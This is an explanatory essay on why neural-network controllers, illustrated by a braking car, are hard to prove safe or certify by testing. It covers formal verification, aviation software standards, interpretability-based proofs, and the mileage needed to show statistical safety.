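# Why learned controllers are hard to prove safe and hard to test in open environments

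## What learned controllers, safety proofs and the long tail are

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor measurements into commands such as braking, steering or thrust. Engineers traditionally worked out those commands by hand from the physics of the machine. For a learned controller, they instead train a model, usually a neural network, on recorded data or through simulated trial and error, and the trained model issues the commands. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea in road vehicles to ALVINN, a 1989 system that learned to steer from camera images and a human driver's steering commands. After training on 150 metres of road, it steered a different stretch for up to 22 miles without intervention.

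A learned controller can drive a car 22 miles, but a well-known argument holds that nobody can show in advance, by proof or by testing, that the car will not hit anything. The example of a single braking car explains most of the terms this argument depends on.

### A car approaching a stopped obstacle

A car driving towards a stationary obstacle in its lane can be described by two quantities, its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. At each time step, of length τ, the controller receives measurements of both and outputs a braking command u. In the simplest model, the next distance is d − τv and the next speed is v − τu, and the controller measures these at the next step. The controller, together with the machine and surroundings it acts on, forms a control loop, in which each action changes later measurements. Errors therefore compound. If the car brakes slightly too gently now,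 it will later be closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be, which makes the controller's task harder.

*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) uses this example with a hand-written braking rule. The rule computes the time to collision, roughly distance divided by speed, along with a second figure called a warning index, and from these it selects no braking, light braking or maximum braking. An engineer can read the whole rule, explain why the car brakes where it does, and work out on paper what happens at each threshold. (The system does contain a neural network, but only to detect the obstacle.)

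A learned controller replaces the rule with a network. In imitation learning, engineers record what human drivers did in many situations and adjust the network until its outputs match. In reinforcement learning, the network issues commands in a simulator, a scoring function rewards stopping in time and penalises crashing, and the training software adjusts the network to raise the expected score. Nobody writes down a threshold in either case. Some versions also drop the distance measurement. For example, the networks in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) compute the braking force from images.

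The control loop creates a problem for imitation learning. Kuutti and colleagues point out that the network's outputs affect its next input on the road, but not during training. A network that brakes a little later than the human demonstrators will therefore reach combinations of distance and speed that the demonstrations never contained.

The network itself is simple arithmetic, repeated. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the previous layer by weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds a constant c, and replaces a negative result with zero:

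y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

One neuron in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) computes ReLU(0.4x₀ − 0.5x₁ − 0.8). If both inputs are 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.9, so the neuron outputs 0. If x₀ rises to 4, the sum is 0.3 and the neuron outputs 0.3. The last layer usually skips the ReLU, and in the braking car its weighted sum is the command u. Training sets the weights and constants.

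A person cannot understand a large neural network by reading its weights, because there are too many of them. The survey by Kuutti and colleagues covers both ALVINN, which had four neurons in its hidden layer, and a later steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, which had 250,000 parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports billions of parameters for the general-purpose models now used in robotics. No one can point to a single weight that makes a car brake for lorries.

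People call such a network a black box, a phrase with two meanings that are easily confused. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, use it to mean that engineers cannot understand the inner workings. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) uses it to mean that the evaluator has no access to them. A manufacturer with access to every weight of its own network can still be unable to interpret it. In the second sense, even a simple braking rule may be a black box to an outside inspector who cannot see it.

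### Testing, estimating and proving

Checking a controller requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. It can apply to the network alone or to the whole loop. For a network alone, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions: whenever the input satisfies the first, the output must satisfy the second. In the car example, the braking command must be close to maximum whenever the obstacle is near and the car is fast. For a whole loop, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires that the system reach a goal set from every allowed starting state and never enter an unsafe state. For the car, the goal is to stand still, and the unsafe states are those where the distance to the obstacle has run out. Passengers' safety depends on the loop specification, because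 a car whose network meets the network-level condition can still hit the obstacle if "near" was defined as too short a distance.

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and observing what happens. A crash shows that the controller can fail, but passing every test doesn't show that it will handle other cases. Testers can also deliberately search for cases that cause failures. This finds more failures but gives no failure rate, because the search favours bad cases.

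Statistical estimation yields an error rate. The tester draws cases at random, as often as they would arise in real use, and infers how the controller will do on cases outside the sample. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) expresses the result as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, which means that with confidence above 1 − δ, the probability of error is at most ε. Both ε and δ stay above zero, so the estimate never excludes failure. It also holds only if the sample matches the actual frequencies of inputs in service, which software engineers call the operational profile. For a car on public roads, people have to estimate those frequencies too.

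Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification for every allowed input, including inputs that nobody has run. A verifier, the software that looks for such proofs, is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A proof about the braking car covers only the equations, weights and range of starting states that the engineers wrote down, so if the equations assume dry tarmac, the proof does not apply on ice.

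*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) shows how much the results of testing and proof can differ for the same controller. The researchers trained a neural network to control a simulated car among other cars and ran it from 1,000 initial conditions without a crash. When they then tried to verify it, the verifier returned 11,059 counterexample regions after 1.9 hours. These are sets of situations in which the network broke the specification. The test runs gave no hint of these regions, because breaking the specification need not end in a crash and a thousand runs cover very little of the input space.

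### Open roads and the long tail

A controller only has to work within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is meant for. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) treat a simulated highway and a simulated urban arterial road as two domains and train separate steering networks for each. A cautious manufacturer might restrict the braking car to dry motorways in daylight.

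That restriction rules out many situations, but the environment is still open, meaning that nobody can list in advance every situation that could arise. A dry motorway at noon is open because other people use it, while a robot arm in a locked cage has a more or less closed environment.

Sort the situations on that motorway by how often they occur. Queues and broken-down cars on the hard shoulder come near the top. Further down is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for much of the risk. Here are three that the braking car might meet:

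- A lorry lies on its side across the lane, with its flat white roof towards the camera.
- A mattress slides off the roof rack of the car in front and is still moving when the controller has to respond to it.
- A driver crouches behind a stopped van to retrieve a wheel nut, mostly hidden by the van's open door.

Suppose that situations of kind i arise with probability pᵢ per mile, and that the controller fails in them with probability qᵢ. The expected number of failures per mile is then the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all kinds. Training and testing reduce qᵢ where pᵢ is large, because there are plenty of examples. The rest of the sum comes increasingly from kinds with a tiny pᵢ, where nobody has measured qᵢ and it could be close to one. Each of these terms is negligible, but their total can still be large if there are enough of them. Whether the tail is that heavy is an empirical question.

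### Two uses of "data-driven control"

The phrase "data-driven control" has two uses. This can confuse readers who look it up and find theorems after being told that no theorems can be proved about data-driven controllers.

In control theory it includes methods that compute a controller for an unknown linear system directly from measurements, with a proof attached. van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, give a good example. Cut down to a single state variable, their system is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), where x is the state, u the control input and w the noise. Nobody knows a, b or the noise, but the engineers do know a bound on how large the noise can be. The method then goes as follows:

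1. Record inputs and states over some period.
2. Discard every pair (a, b) that could explain the record only with more noise than the bound permits. The true pair is among those left.
3. Look for one number k such that the controller u = kx gives |a + bk| < 1 for every remaining pair.

If such a k exists, deviations shrink at each step apart from fresh noise, whichever remaining pair is the true one. In the general version, matrices replace the numbers, and van Waarde and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the data to permit this type of controller. The guarantee assumes that the system is linear and that the noise stays within its bound. Schoellig and colleagues show what happens when the system is not linear, using a related method on a simulated car that has to reach a target position. On flat ground, where the system is linear, the theory requires at least 51 data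 points, and with that many the controller matched one that had the exact model. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data, and some error remained.

In the argument about learned controllers, "data-driven" refers instead to large networks fitted to driving records or to simulated trial and error. In their comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the system as "none intrinsic". The linear theorems show that some controllers learned from data have proofs, but they don't apply to a camera-driven braking network, because neither the network nor the road is linear.

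### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To certify a controller is to show, before release, that it is acceptably safe throughout its operational design domain. There are two ways to show this, proof and testing (statistical estimation counts as testing).
2. A proof requires engineers to analyse how the controller turns measurements into actions.
3. A large learned network is too opaque for that analysis.
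4. So proof cannot certify the controller.
5. Testing supports a verdict only on kinds of situation that testers can meet or stage often enough.
6. In an open environment, much of the risk lies in a long tail of situations too rare and too varied for that.
7. So testing cannot certify the controller. Neither route is open.

Steps 2 to 4 concern opacity, and steps 5 to 7 concern rarity. Kuutti and colleagues connect the two. They write that nobody can test a network in every environment it will meet, and that it is hard to ensure its outputs stay safe in new environments without understanding how it reaches them. Testing was always incomplete for hand-written rules too, but this was tolerable because an engineer could read the rule and reason about untested cases, which opacity prevents.

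The problem of rare events has little to do with learning itself. Nolte and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an open world arises however engineers build the system. A car with a hand-written braking rule can also encounter an overturned lorry.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks because "black box" has two meanings. Some proof methods need a network's weights but no human understanding of it, so software can analyze a network that its makers don't understand, though how large a network it can handle is a separate question. Some people who accept most of the premises also don't accept the conclusion. Bensalem and colleagues consider a guarantee of no failures infeasible in practice and propose statistical guarantees for a network that runs alongside a monitor.

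The main replies are these:

- Software can compute, from the weights alone, limits that a network's output cannot exceed for a whole range of inputs.
- By combining the network with equations for the machine, software can enclose the reachable set, all the states the system can get into from its allowed starting states, and check that none of them is a crash.
- Engineers can leave the network unproved and prove a guard instead, a simple checker that runs beside it and overrides it when a safety rule is about to be broken.
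- Rare-event simulation can sample dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct the estimate for having done so.
- Vehicles already on the road keep meeting rare situations, and each one can go into training and testing, so the untested part of the tail should shrink with mileage.
- Certification need not rest on a single proof or test campaign, since a safety case can combine many kinds of evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

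## The case that an opaque controller cannot be argued safe

Aviation's unusually explicit rules for safety-critical software illustrate the problem with opaque controllers. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts programs into levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Developers must show more at the higher levels, and most of what they must show assumes that somebody can read the program.

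### How engineers assure ordinary software

For the hand-written braking rule, with its three levels of braking, developers begin with a high-level requirement, for example that the car must stop before a stationary obstacle. They refine it into low-level requirements, which DO-178C defines as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". One might require maximum braking whenever the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. An engineer then writes that requirement's number in a comment above the lines that implement it.

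A trace is a comment that links code to the requirement it implements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a trace does not formally justify the code, but that writing one makes people think about a justification. Code that nobody can trace to a requirement may do something unwanted, and a requirement with no code behind it has often been forgotten.

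Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines full statement coverage as running every statement at least once. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same. If the rule is to brake when the obstacle is near and the car is fast, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the car brakes. A line that no requirements-based test reaches suggests that a test is missing or that the line should not be there.

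Reviewers also read the code, and engineers may prove invariants for the most critical parts. An invariant is a condition that holds throughout every run. One invariant of the braking rule might be that, other things being equal, a shorter time to collision never produces weaker braking. An engineer can check that by comparing the three branches. Such proofs take a lot of work for larger programs. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took about 200,000 handwritten lines and 25 to 30 person-years. But the people who wrote the proof could find out what each line of the kernel was for.

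### The same methods applied to a network

The code that runs a simple network is short because it repeats the same arithmetic for every neuron. The same half page of code could brake a car or recognise handwriting, depending on the weights.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares the objectives of DO-178C with what can be shown for a neural network. Tracing fails because nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. Coverage fails because it is far too easy to achieve. The paper cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. The only decision in the code is whether a sum is below zero, and among thousands of neurons almost any input puts some sums below zero and others above it. Full coverage therefore shows little more than that testers have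 run the network, whereas for the hand-written rule it shows that they have tried every branch.

Developers could try to avoid this problem by treating the weights as configuration data. DO-178C allows such files but requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small set of parameters but impossible for a large network. Reviewers can confirm that the multiplication is correct, but they won't learn from this when the car brakes. An engineer who tried to prove an invariant branch by branch would face up to 2³⁰⁰ branches that nobody designed, even in a network of only 300 neurons.

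The European aviation regulator EASA accepts much of this diagnosis. In 2026 it wrote that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down in the conventional way. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a level D network can still meet every objective, largely because the standard does not require low-level requirements at that level. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report demonstrations up to level C for a few applications, such as classifying runway signs, but describe standard methods as insufficient at higher levels. Many learned controllers would have to qualify at those higher levels, because a wrong command from a flight controller can be catastrophic.

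Aravantinos and Diehl trace the problem to the tasks people give networks. If engineers could refine "recognise pedestrians" into low-level requirements, they could write the code by hand and would not need a network.

Christensen and colleagues describe an exception. Their networks compress a huge existing table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and that table serves as the specification. The researchers can therefore run a network on every entry and store the correct advice for the ones it gets wrong in a small table that overrides it, without having to understand the network's weights. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system reproduced all of them. The check covers only the table's grid points, though aircraft also fly between them. No such table exists for a controller that brakes based on camera images.

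### Two kinds of black box

The collision-avoidance networks are black boxes in that people cannot interpret them, but the engineers who checked them had access to every weight. Lack of access is a separate problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls the need for access an insurmountable barrier to formally verifying proprietary commercial models. That barrier applies to outside inspectors, but not to the manufacturer or a regulator that can demand the weights.

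A verifier with the weights has the exact function the network computes. If both inputs to the earlier neuron, ReLU(0.4x₀ − 0.5x₁ − 0.8), lie between 0 and 4, the sum inside is at most 0.8, so the output lies between 0 and 0.8. This proves the bound without explaining the neuron's role.

Some argue that a learned controller cannot be proved safe because a large network is too opaque to analyse. If "opaque" means that the checker lacks the weights, this is false for the manufacturer, who has them. If it means that people cannot interpret the weights, the network is opaque, but software can still analyse it. The common version of the argument seems sound only because it relies on switching between these two meanings.

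Jackson and colleagues avoid this mistake. They question whether verification is feasible "at any cost" for cars that rely heavily on machine learning. Their reasons are that nobody has a clear specification for perception and that verifiers could not handle networks of the necessary size and kind. Both problems could remain even if people understood the network perfectly.

A better version of the opacity argument concerns how engineers reason without a complete proof. Jackson and colleagues observe that confidence in a new skyscraper comes from analysing its structure, since each design is unique and harmless tests reveal little. Someone who reads the braking rule can reason in a similar way about a case that no test or specification covers. The rule uses only a few computed figures, so the obstacle's colour can matter only if it affects the measurements. With a network that takes in images,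 nobody can rule out that colour matters without checking, and a proof for one range of inputs gives no reason to expect the same outside it. A network is also harder to repair, because retraining may alter every weight and invalidate the earlier proof, whereas an engineer can correct one threshold in the rule and know what else will change.

Opacity takes away the informal reasoning that fills the gaps between proofs and tests, though it does not prevent proof. In an open environment there are many such gaps.

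### End-to-end and modular driving systems

How much engineers lose depends on how they divide up the system. An end-to-end controller uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands. An early example is the NVIDIA steering network that Kuutti and colleagues describe. It had 27 million connections and completed a 10-mile highway test without intervention, although the measure excluded lane changes and turns. A modular system splits the task, typically into one part that lists objects and their positions, another that predicts their movements, and a third that plans a path.

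In a modular braking car, engineers can compare the detector's distance estimate with the true distance and write requirements for the braking rule in metres and metres per second. After a crash, they can find out whether the detector missed the obstacle or the rule braked too late. In the end-to-end car, they have only images and commands, so they would have to write requirements in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how to define an obstacle that way.

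The modular design moves much of the opacity into perception. Perception typically relies on large unverified networks, and Jackson and colleagues consider it more complicated and error-prone than control in autonomous cars. A proof that the braking rule stops the car in time has to assume the detector measured the distance correctly. Intermediate outputs also help only as far as the rest of the system depends on them. If the planner receives thousands of unlabelled numbers along with the list of objects, the list can be correct while the plan is wrong for reasons nobody can see.

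Developers have reasons to give up some of this separation. The robotaxi company Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights become unmaintainable at scale, and that fewer, larger models make better use of data. But it rejects a single network from pixels to steering because of the risk of "black box failures". Its cars have a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

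The post promotes Waymo's own product, so it is better evidence of which design Waymo chose than of how well that design works. Checking trajectories makes sense because people can write rules about where a car may go and how hard it may brake. But Waymo describes the checking layer as "AI-based" too, so an inspector would want to know how much of it consists of fixed rules.

### Interpretability as a route to proof

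Another response is to turn the network into a readable controller. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained a network by reinforcement learning, then trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple comparisons, to imitate it. The tree replaced the network as the controller, so their proofs about the tree held even if it imitated the network badly. They proved that one tree never lost a toy version of Pong and that another was stable at balancing a pole on a cart. These trees took in a few quantities such as positions and speeds. A tree that compared individual pixels would probably be too large to read.

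Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the network and measured how much understanding it helps in writing a proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out that each network uses a simple method. It gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down, then copies the number with the most weight.

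The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Each produces a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The table gives averages for four of them.

| Strategy | Use of the account | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: runs all 16.8 million inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Splits the network into three paths and ignores most of the effect of order | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
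| Sub-cubic | Uses the whole account | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | Uses the whole account, but combines its parts more crudely | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force left about a billion and the shorter proofs left between roughly 4,000 and 16,000, so shorter proofs went with more understanding. The accuracy of that understanding also mattered. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that more closely fitted the proof's account of how they work, though even in the clearest case the fit explained only about 40% of the variation in tightness.

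This supports a modest form of the opacity argument, in which a lack of understanding makes proofs longer. But the evidence comes from a toy task, and a minimum accuracy is a weak safety guarantee, because a controller with 95% guaranteed accuracy could still fail every time a pedestrian steps out.

The method also has trouble with whatever the account leaves out. These leftovers look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, gives a formula for how this happens from layer to layer:

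εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is an upper bound on the gap between the network and its readable description after layer l, Kₗ is the most that layer can magnify a difference, and δₗ is the new error at that layer. If each layer can double a difference, a gap of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. Real errors may largely cancel, but a proof can't assume this unless someone can show why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

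The follow-up also aims to avoid the need for people to write a new proof for each network. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that redescribes the activity in many layers as a combination of features that people can label. It then outlines a procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters, the procedure gave meaningful bounds for single layers, but the bounds for the whole model were too loose to guarantee anything.

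### A plausible explanation as a premise

Convincing explanations of how a network works are often incomplete or wrong. If engineers assume an explanation is accurate because experts agree on it, they avoid the much harder work of proving it, but their deduction that the controller is safe may rest on a flawed premise.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained on an algebra task, such as working out the combined effect of two rearrangements of five objects. Wu and colleagues tried to turn two earlier teams' differing explanations of these networks into proofs, but could not get a useful guarantee from either. Their own, fuller explanation let them prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time brute force takes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out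 that an influential account of a network that does clock arithmetic did not explain how one of the network's main layers computes its output.

Wu and colleagues use an explanation without trusting it:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. For each input, calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to the next best one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones.
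4. Count the input as correct only if the preference is large enough to survive that difference.

A bad explanation makes the limit in step 3 large, which weakens the guarantee. Wu and colleagues note that a verifier that relied on the explanation without checking it would be unsound, because a false explanation could then produce a false guarantee.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested how often explanations fail this kind of check on four networks, including one that processes images from a taxiing aircraft. The explanations were circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly account for its behaviour. The usual way to find a circuit is to remove components one at a time as long as the outputs barely change on sampled inputs. When they checked the resulting circuits on every input in a small region around the samples, only 9.5% of those for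 the taxiing network stayed close to the full network. The best figure for any of the four networks was 46.5%. Requiring a proof before each removal raised the figure to 100%. For the taxiing network, this added about one component to the average circuit and increased the search time from a hundredth of a second to three minutes.

Explanations of larger networks can be fragile too. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined readable stand-ins for parts of language models. In one example, a slight rewording changed the dominant features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Training a stand-in for GPT-2 with the verifier's results in mind reduced the proven limit on the stand-in's error by about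 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its twenty strongest features that the feature would survive a change of synonyms. They also had to treat each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot follow a set of inputs through an entire language model. Proving that an explanation is accurate therefore runs into the same limits of scale as proving something about the network directly.

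## The case that testing cannot reach the rare events that matter

Testers can run a controller and count its failures without understanding its weights. But the failures that matter are very rare, so testing for them takes a long time. Two NASA researchers calculated how much testing time ordinary software would need. Their calculation does not depend on what is inside the program, so it applies equally to a neural network.

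### Waiting for a one-in-a-billion failure

Life-critical systems such as flight controls have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. Software does not wear out, but its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures look random from outside. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

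1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who run n copies at once should expect to wait 10¹⁰/n hours for the first failure. With one copy, that is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it is still about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at a time. A single failure would also be far too little data to estimate the rate precisely. Simulation can shorten the wait, but the result then depends on the simulator.

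Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how much confidence a test without failures justifies. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the simplest version of their calculation gives the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A system that has run for a year without failing thus has an even chance of doing so for another year. To reduce the risk of failure in a ten-hour mission to 10⁻⁹, the tester would again need about 10¹⁰ hours without a failure. Justifying the same claim with less testing would require strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

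### Repairs and redundancy

These calculations assume that the program stays fixed, but in practice testers repair the bugs they find. Reliability growth models are meant to account for these repairs. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the bug and continue. If the failure rate falls in a regular pattern, they fit a curve to it and use the curve to estimate the latest version's failure rate without testing that version from scratch.

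Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, and the fitted curve dropped by a factor of about four with each bug removed. A system that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the 10⁻⁹ target, and the curve reaches that level once testers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers would wait about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

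This holds even if the curve is exactly right, because a bug must cause a failure before anyone can remove it this way. Butler and Finelli quote Littlewood's remark that, even if a system had become reliable enough, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

Engineers might instead run three separately built versions and take a majority vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so they seemingly don't need to measure the much lower system failure rate directly.

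Combining several versions of a program runs into the same testing problem, because the assumption that they fail independently also has to be tested. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A smaller departure from independence could easily go unnoticed. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and testers who then assumed independence would estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low. Neural networks trained on the same driving records have an obvious common source of failure, since the same rare situations are missing from all their training data.

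### How far a car would have to drive

Cars do not have to meet aviation's standard. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour. That rate is thousands of times higher than the failure rate in the NASA example, so testing should be easier. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to compare a self-driving car's death rate with that of human drivers.

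Their simplest test asks for a long drive without a death. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F the probability of getting through that mile safely. If miles are independent, the probability of n safe miles in a row is Rⁿ. Testers want a clean run so long that a car as bad as the benchmark would be unlikely to manage it by luck. For a confidence level C, they set that chance to 1 − C:

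Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, the required distance is about 3/F, where F is the number of deaths per mile. This is because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small F, ln(R) is about −F, where R = 1 − F. The required distance is therefore about three times the average distance between deaths. With F at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, it is 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

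A clean run is the best case. If one death occurs, the same formula extended to allow for it requires about 435 million miles. A clean run also shows only that the rate is probably below the benchmark, and Kalra and Paddock go on to consider more informative tests:

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
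| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles arises because random counts fluctuate by about their square root. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers need to observe x deaths, where 1.96/√x = 0.2, so x is about 96. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths were expected, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

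For the comparison with human drivers, let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the car's lower one. The formula is

n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 gives a car that is no better than a human driver at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a car that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The test would take just over 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, and the fleet would kill roughly 100 people. Smaller improvements are much harder to show because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

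The table also shows that a few million miles of testing can provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries. But a car can have few minor collisions and still handle one rare type of high-speed emergency badly, so a good injury record does not establish a low death rate.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that calculations of this type rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using a method suited to small counts, Young concludes that fleets in California, China and the United States as a whole need only millions of miles, though Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are already so safe. The criticism does not apply to the 275 million figure, which does not use the approximation. The type of limit Young uses would reduce that figure only to about 211 million at the same benchmark. The figures in the billions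 do use the approximation, but they involve about 100 expected deaths, enough for it to work well. The two sides differ mostly because they ask different questions, and showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much less driving than showing how much safer it is.

The benchmark also varies from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At its 2022 figure of 1.34, the distance that must be driven without a death falls to about 224 million miles, which does not change the argument much.

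A more serious problem is that the formulas assume neither the car nor its surroundings change during testing. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, pointed out in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that each software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier miles. Developers can argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one, but they need separate evidence for that.

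Testers could reduce the mileage by also using other evidence, an option that Littlewood and Strigini's argument leaves open. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the RAND question with conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines road tests with whatever limited knowledge testers already have and makes pessimistic assumptions about the rest. Testers have less other evidence for a large network, because nobody can gain confidence in it by reading the network.

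### Too many combinations to try

Testers could work through situations systematically instead of waiting for them to arise on the road. For the braking car, they might vary its speed, its starting distance, the height, width and colour of the obstacle, the grip and slope of the road, the rain, the angle of the sun and the distance to the car behind. With ten values for each of these ten parameters, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,200 years to test at ten seconds each.

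A million simulators running in parallel could test every combination of ten parameters, with ten values each, in a little over a day. But ten parameters describe only a very simple scene, with one obstacle and no pedestrians. Twenty parameters with ten values each make 10²⁰ combinations, which would take the same simulators 32 million years. Ten values are also too coarse for something like the angle of the sun, because a network might fail only within a narrow range that they miss.

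This rules out trying every combination, but it is a weaker argument against testing than it seems. If testers draw cases at random, in the proportions that arise in service, they need about 3/F cases however many parameters there are. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people it asks, and hardly at all on how many ways people can differ.

Testers could also group similar cases. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort recordings of motorway traffic into a limited number of categories. They then asked how many recordings it takes to be confident of having seen every category, including a hypothetical one that has not yet appeared. This is known as the coupon collector's problem, after completing a set of coupons that arrive at random.

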